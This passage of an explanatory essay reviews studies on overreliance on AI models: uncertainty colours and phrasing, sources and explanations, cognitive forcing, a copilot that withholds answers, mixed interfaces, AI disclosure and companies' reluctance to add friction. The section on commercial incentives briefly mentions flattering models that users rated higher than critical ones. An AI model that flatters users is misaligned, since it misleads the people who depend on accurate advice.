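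The colours helped because they prompted people to ask again. Among those who opened the last task by requesting the full comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question, against 2 of 19 without. But asking again was unusually effective here because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first in that task. An ordinary assistant may repeat its mistake, in which case a red number helps only people who check another source.

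*To Rely or Not to Rely?* reports less encouraging results for highlighting. It tested three designs on difficult questions, some from the American law school admission test. Highlighting uncertain words reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance overall, and people took longer. Removing the direct answer had the same drawbacks. On the law school questions, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen improved appropriate reliance without significantly increasing the time people took. But people might no longer notice the disclaimer after a month, just as programmers quickly stop reading permission prompts.

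### Putting doubt into words

An assistant can also express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on its opening words. They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean much the same, but the percentages are all multiples of four, so the 16-point gap between them may come from only about four judgements. People treated "I'm not sure" almost as a refusal to answer, so an assistant that used it for answers with a 70% chance of being right would lead them to reject many correct answers.

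Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, suggests first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It warns that such measures can backfire and that developers should test them with their own users. In the 2024 experiment behind this advice, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI, and the others saw replies from an AI search engine that was right about four of the eight. For two of the groups with AI, half the replies began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person or impersonally, as in "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

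People answered 64% of the questions correctly when the assistant expressed no doubt, 68% when it expressed doubt impersonally, and 73% when it expressed doubt in the first person. Only first-person doubt led to significantly better accuracy than no doubt. It also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal doubt did not. People without any AI had the highest accuracy, at 74%.

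The researchers had chosen at random which replies would express doubt, so the doubt contained no information about which answers were wrong. It still helped because the AI was wrong so often that almost any push towards distrust paid off. In the impersonal group, expressing doubt raised W from 32.8% to 48.0% and lowered R from 94.8% to 83.1%. At those rates, random doubt improves decisions only if

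(1 − p) × 15.2 > p × 11.7, or p < 57%.

With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, each reply that expressed doubt at random would lower accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The first-person version did less damage to right answers, and its break-even point is about 74%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but most current assistants are well above both break-even points on ordinary factual questions.

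Colours and phrases that signal confidence therefore help only when the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and marks 15 as doubtful. If 8 of the wrong answers are among those 15, a user who checks only the marked answers will find 8 mistakes. If the marks are random, the user can expect to find only one or two, and may trust the unmarked answers more than if there were no marks.

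An assistant's confidence needs to match its accuracy on average, but it also needs to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. If an assistant is "90% sure" of every answer, users can't tell from its confidence which ones are wrong, even if 90% of them are right.

Spatharioti and colleagues point out that the probabilities behind their colours don't necessarily match correctness, and that training a model on people's preferences can make the match worse. They had to use the older GPT-3 because OpenAI didn't provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5. A low probability may also mean only that the model could have worded the same fact in several ways. In research they cite by Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the code to which the model had assigned a low probability.

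### Sources and explanations

An assistant can give the user something to check instead of rating its own answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested sources and explanations separately. The explanations gave details supporting the answer but did not necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. The 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with access to replies from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time.

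| What the reply contained | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Rating of a wrong reply's justification (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% | 2.8 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% | 5.5 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 32% | 3.9 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 23% | 5.4 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, much as in the loan experiment. Without sources, people rated the justifications for wrong and right answers the same, 5.5 out of 7, so their ratings didn't reflect whether the answer was true. Sources helped with both right and wrong answers, but people took longer. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources raised the average time from about 53 seconds to 83.

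In this experiment, sources alone led to the most correct decisions, 52.6%, compared with 51.5% for sources with an explanation. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would decide correctly 71% of the time with sources alone and 77% with both. A developer of an accurate assistant therefore has a good reason to include explanations, even though explanations make the remaining mistakes more convincing.

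Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 did so every time. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time and those who didn't were right 24% of the time. Clicking roughly doubled the time a question took. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have done better because they were more careful to begin with. The links in the study were real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links could do harm, because some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

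People also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, though they still agreed with 70% of them, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent. In one contradictory case, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Only three questions had such contradictions, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but they didn't test this.

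Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 people in China aged 60 or over screenshots of a chat about travel or sleep. Half also saw a row of source labels and a note recommending that they check the answer. This group had a stronger intention to check (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale) and found the assistant slightly less trustworthy. Both groups had about the same intention to rely on the advice.

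When the survey later offered optional source information, 42% of this group opened it, compared with 27% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment (p = 0.07). The experiment tested the labels and the note together, so we can't tell which of them worked. The labels were also placeholders such as "authoritative source A", and the answers contained no errors, so the experiment provides evidence about what people intend to do but couldn't measure overreliance.

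### Making people think first

Sources only help people who open them. Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking, for example by making people wait for it or give their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

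Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others press a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose for themselves first and then reconsider. The results didn't differ significantly between the three forcing designs, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
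| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance but didn't improve overall results, and people using them still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people without AI. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that when its suggestion was correct, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if the suggestion appeared at once and 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing seems to have replaced some overreliance with underreliance.

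People found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs, they handled the AI's mistakes best with the ones they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding thinking with those who don't. Forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the group that enjoys demanding thinking also became significantly better at choosing the best replacement. That group was the one that liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

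People in the hotel-review and loan experiments also had to choose first and then reconsider, so the results may underestimate how often people follow wrong answers at home.

### An assistant that won't give the answer

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, built a "copilot" that taught people how to check claims without giving them the answer. They gave each of 261 people one medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group had ordinary search results. A second group also had an AI overview at the top, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. A third group had both, plus the copilot, which suggested habits such as looking up who runs a website.

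| | Correct answers | Opened at least one search result |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| With a wrong AI overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| With a wrong AI overview and the copilot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The copilot may have undone some of the harm from the overview, but a nine-point difference between groups of this size could easily be chance. The paper describes the copilot group as matching the group with search results only, which is generous, because the copilot group's odds of a right answer were about half as high. That difference (p = 0.043) met the usual 0.05 threshold and missed only the stricter one that the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses.

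People spent about three minutes on average talking through how to check with the copilot, usually before searching, and then checked less themselves, opening fewer pages than anyone else. The copilot had no access to their search results, so it could give only general advice.

Many users pressed the copilot for the answer anyway. One asked, "Can you tell me?" Another reasonably objected, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others appreciated the questions, and one said the copilot "made me think". The experiment ended after a single question, so it couldn't show whether these people would search better later. The students in Turkey who used GPT Tutor also got guidance instead of solutions, but they had an exam to prepare for, while someone with a sore back mostly wants to know whether traction works.

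### Joining chat to documents and controls

Other designers change the interface around the answer rather than the answer itself. In many assistants, a draft now opens as an editable document next to the chat, so the user can correct one sentence or select it and ask for a different version. Some tools add sliders and menus for choices that are hard to describe. A model can also generate a small interface on request, such as a table with filters for comparing flats.

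Suppose the club treasurer asks for average monthly spending again. A mixed interface could show the £600 next to the column of figures, highlight the two empty months and offer a switch for counting them as zero. When she flips the switch, the average changes to £500. She doesn't need to know any function names, and she can see the assumption that was missing from the chat reply.

In *Beyond the Conversational Paradigm*, Colazzo (2026) places these designs on a range from pure chat to largely graphical interfaces and argues that no point on it is best for everyone. Direct manipulation may suit specialised tasks, while plain chat may suit beginners and people who are still exploring. The factory experiment gives some reason to doubt that chat suits people who are still exploring, because several participants wanted the dashboard when they didn't yet know what to ask and the chatbot once they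 did.

Colazzo also proposes interfaces that shift along the range to suit the user and the task. This could remove controls people don't need, but a screen that rearranges itself is harder to learn, and Shneiderman would have objected to the loss of predictability. The paper is a plan for doctoral research. It reports no results and leaves the risks and benefits of different points on the range as open questions.

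The evidence so far comes mostly from comparisons of separate interfaces. Colazzo cites research by Gupta and colleagues in which a conversational interface built more trust and satisfaction than a graphical one, but more trust doesn't help people when the advice is wrong. In the event-search experiment, people chose events they valued more when they had both chat and filters than when they had only one. This is a benefit in satisfaction, but the experiment included no planted errors, so it couldn't show an effect on overreliance.

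Visible controls don't protect users by themselves. In the loan experiment, a dashboard of explanations made people abandon more right answers even without a conversation. A generated interface can also contain the model's mistakes. If the model missed the empty months, it won't create a switch for them, and the treasurer may trust a neat panel of other controls more than she would have trusted a sentence. The original spreadsheet is a better check because the model didn't make it. To find out whether mixed interfaces reduce overreliance, researchers could give people the same wrong answer in a chat, in a chat next to the data, and in a generated interface, then count how many notice the error in each.

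### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets a simpler requirement. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people to inform them clearly, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. Providers can leave out this notice if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and attentive person. A chatbot that everyone knows is an AI product may need no notice, while a telephone assistant with a convincing human voice generally does. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, while the oversight duties in Article 14 do not yet apply.

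Telling people that an answer comes from AI probably changes how they judge it, at least a little. In the sunscreen experiment, people found information less credible from a chatbot than from a scientist, but the information was accurate, so their doubt was no sign of better judgement. People who know they are using AI also still follow its mistakes. The instructions in the car experiment described the tool as AI, yet everyone who got a wrong answer from it chose the wrong car.

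Labeling every answer as machine-written doesn't help people identify the wrong ones. At best it makes them a little more careful with all answers, like the random expressions of doubt in the medical experiment. A direct test would show everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers, but tell only half the participants that a machine wrote them. Disclosure also has purposes besides its effect on reliance. People may want to know whether a person is listening, or may decide not to tell a machine something they would tell a nurse.

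### Why a company may not want friction

Designs that slow people down are hard to sell. Buçinca and colleagues expect that users may resist products with forcing designs. First-person expressions of doubt made people less willing to use the search engine, and people rated the flattering models that Cheng and colleagues tested higher than the more critical ones. Users notice a delay immediately but rarely learn about the mistake it prevented. A company that judges its designs by ratings or time spent with the product will therefore tend to remove friction, even if it prevents mistakes.

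Companies also have a better reason to avoid forcing designs, which take up a lot of people's time for each mistake they prevent when the assistant is rarely wrong. Suppose an assistant makes people wait 30 seconds for each of 1,000 answers, or 500 minutes in total, and the wait lowers the share of wrong answers they follow by 16 percentage points, as the forcing designs did on average. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, people will avoid 40 mistakes and wait 12.5 minutes for each one avoided. If only 1% are wrong, they will avoid fewer than two and wait more than five hours for each.

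Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision considerably. An assistant could answer most questions at once and ask for the user's own view first when it is unsure or a mistake would be serious. This again requires the assistant's confidence to match its accuracy, and the company must be willing to annoy its users occasionally. A bank or hospital that loses money when its employees make mistakes has more reason to accept that annoyance than a company whose users can switch to a faster assistant.
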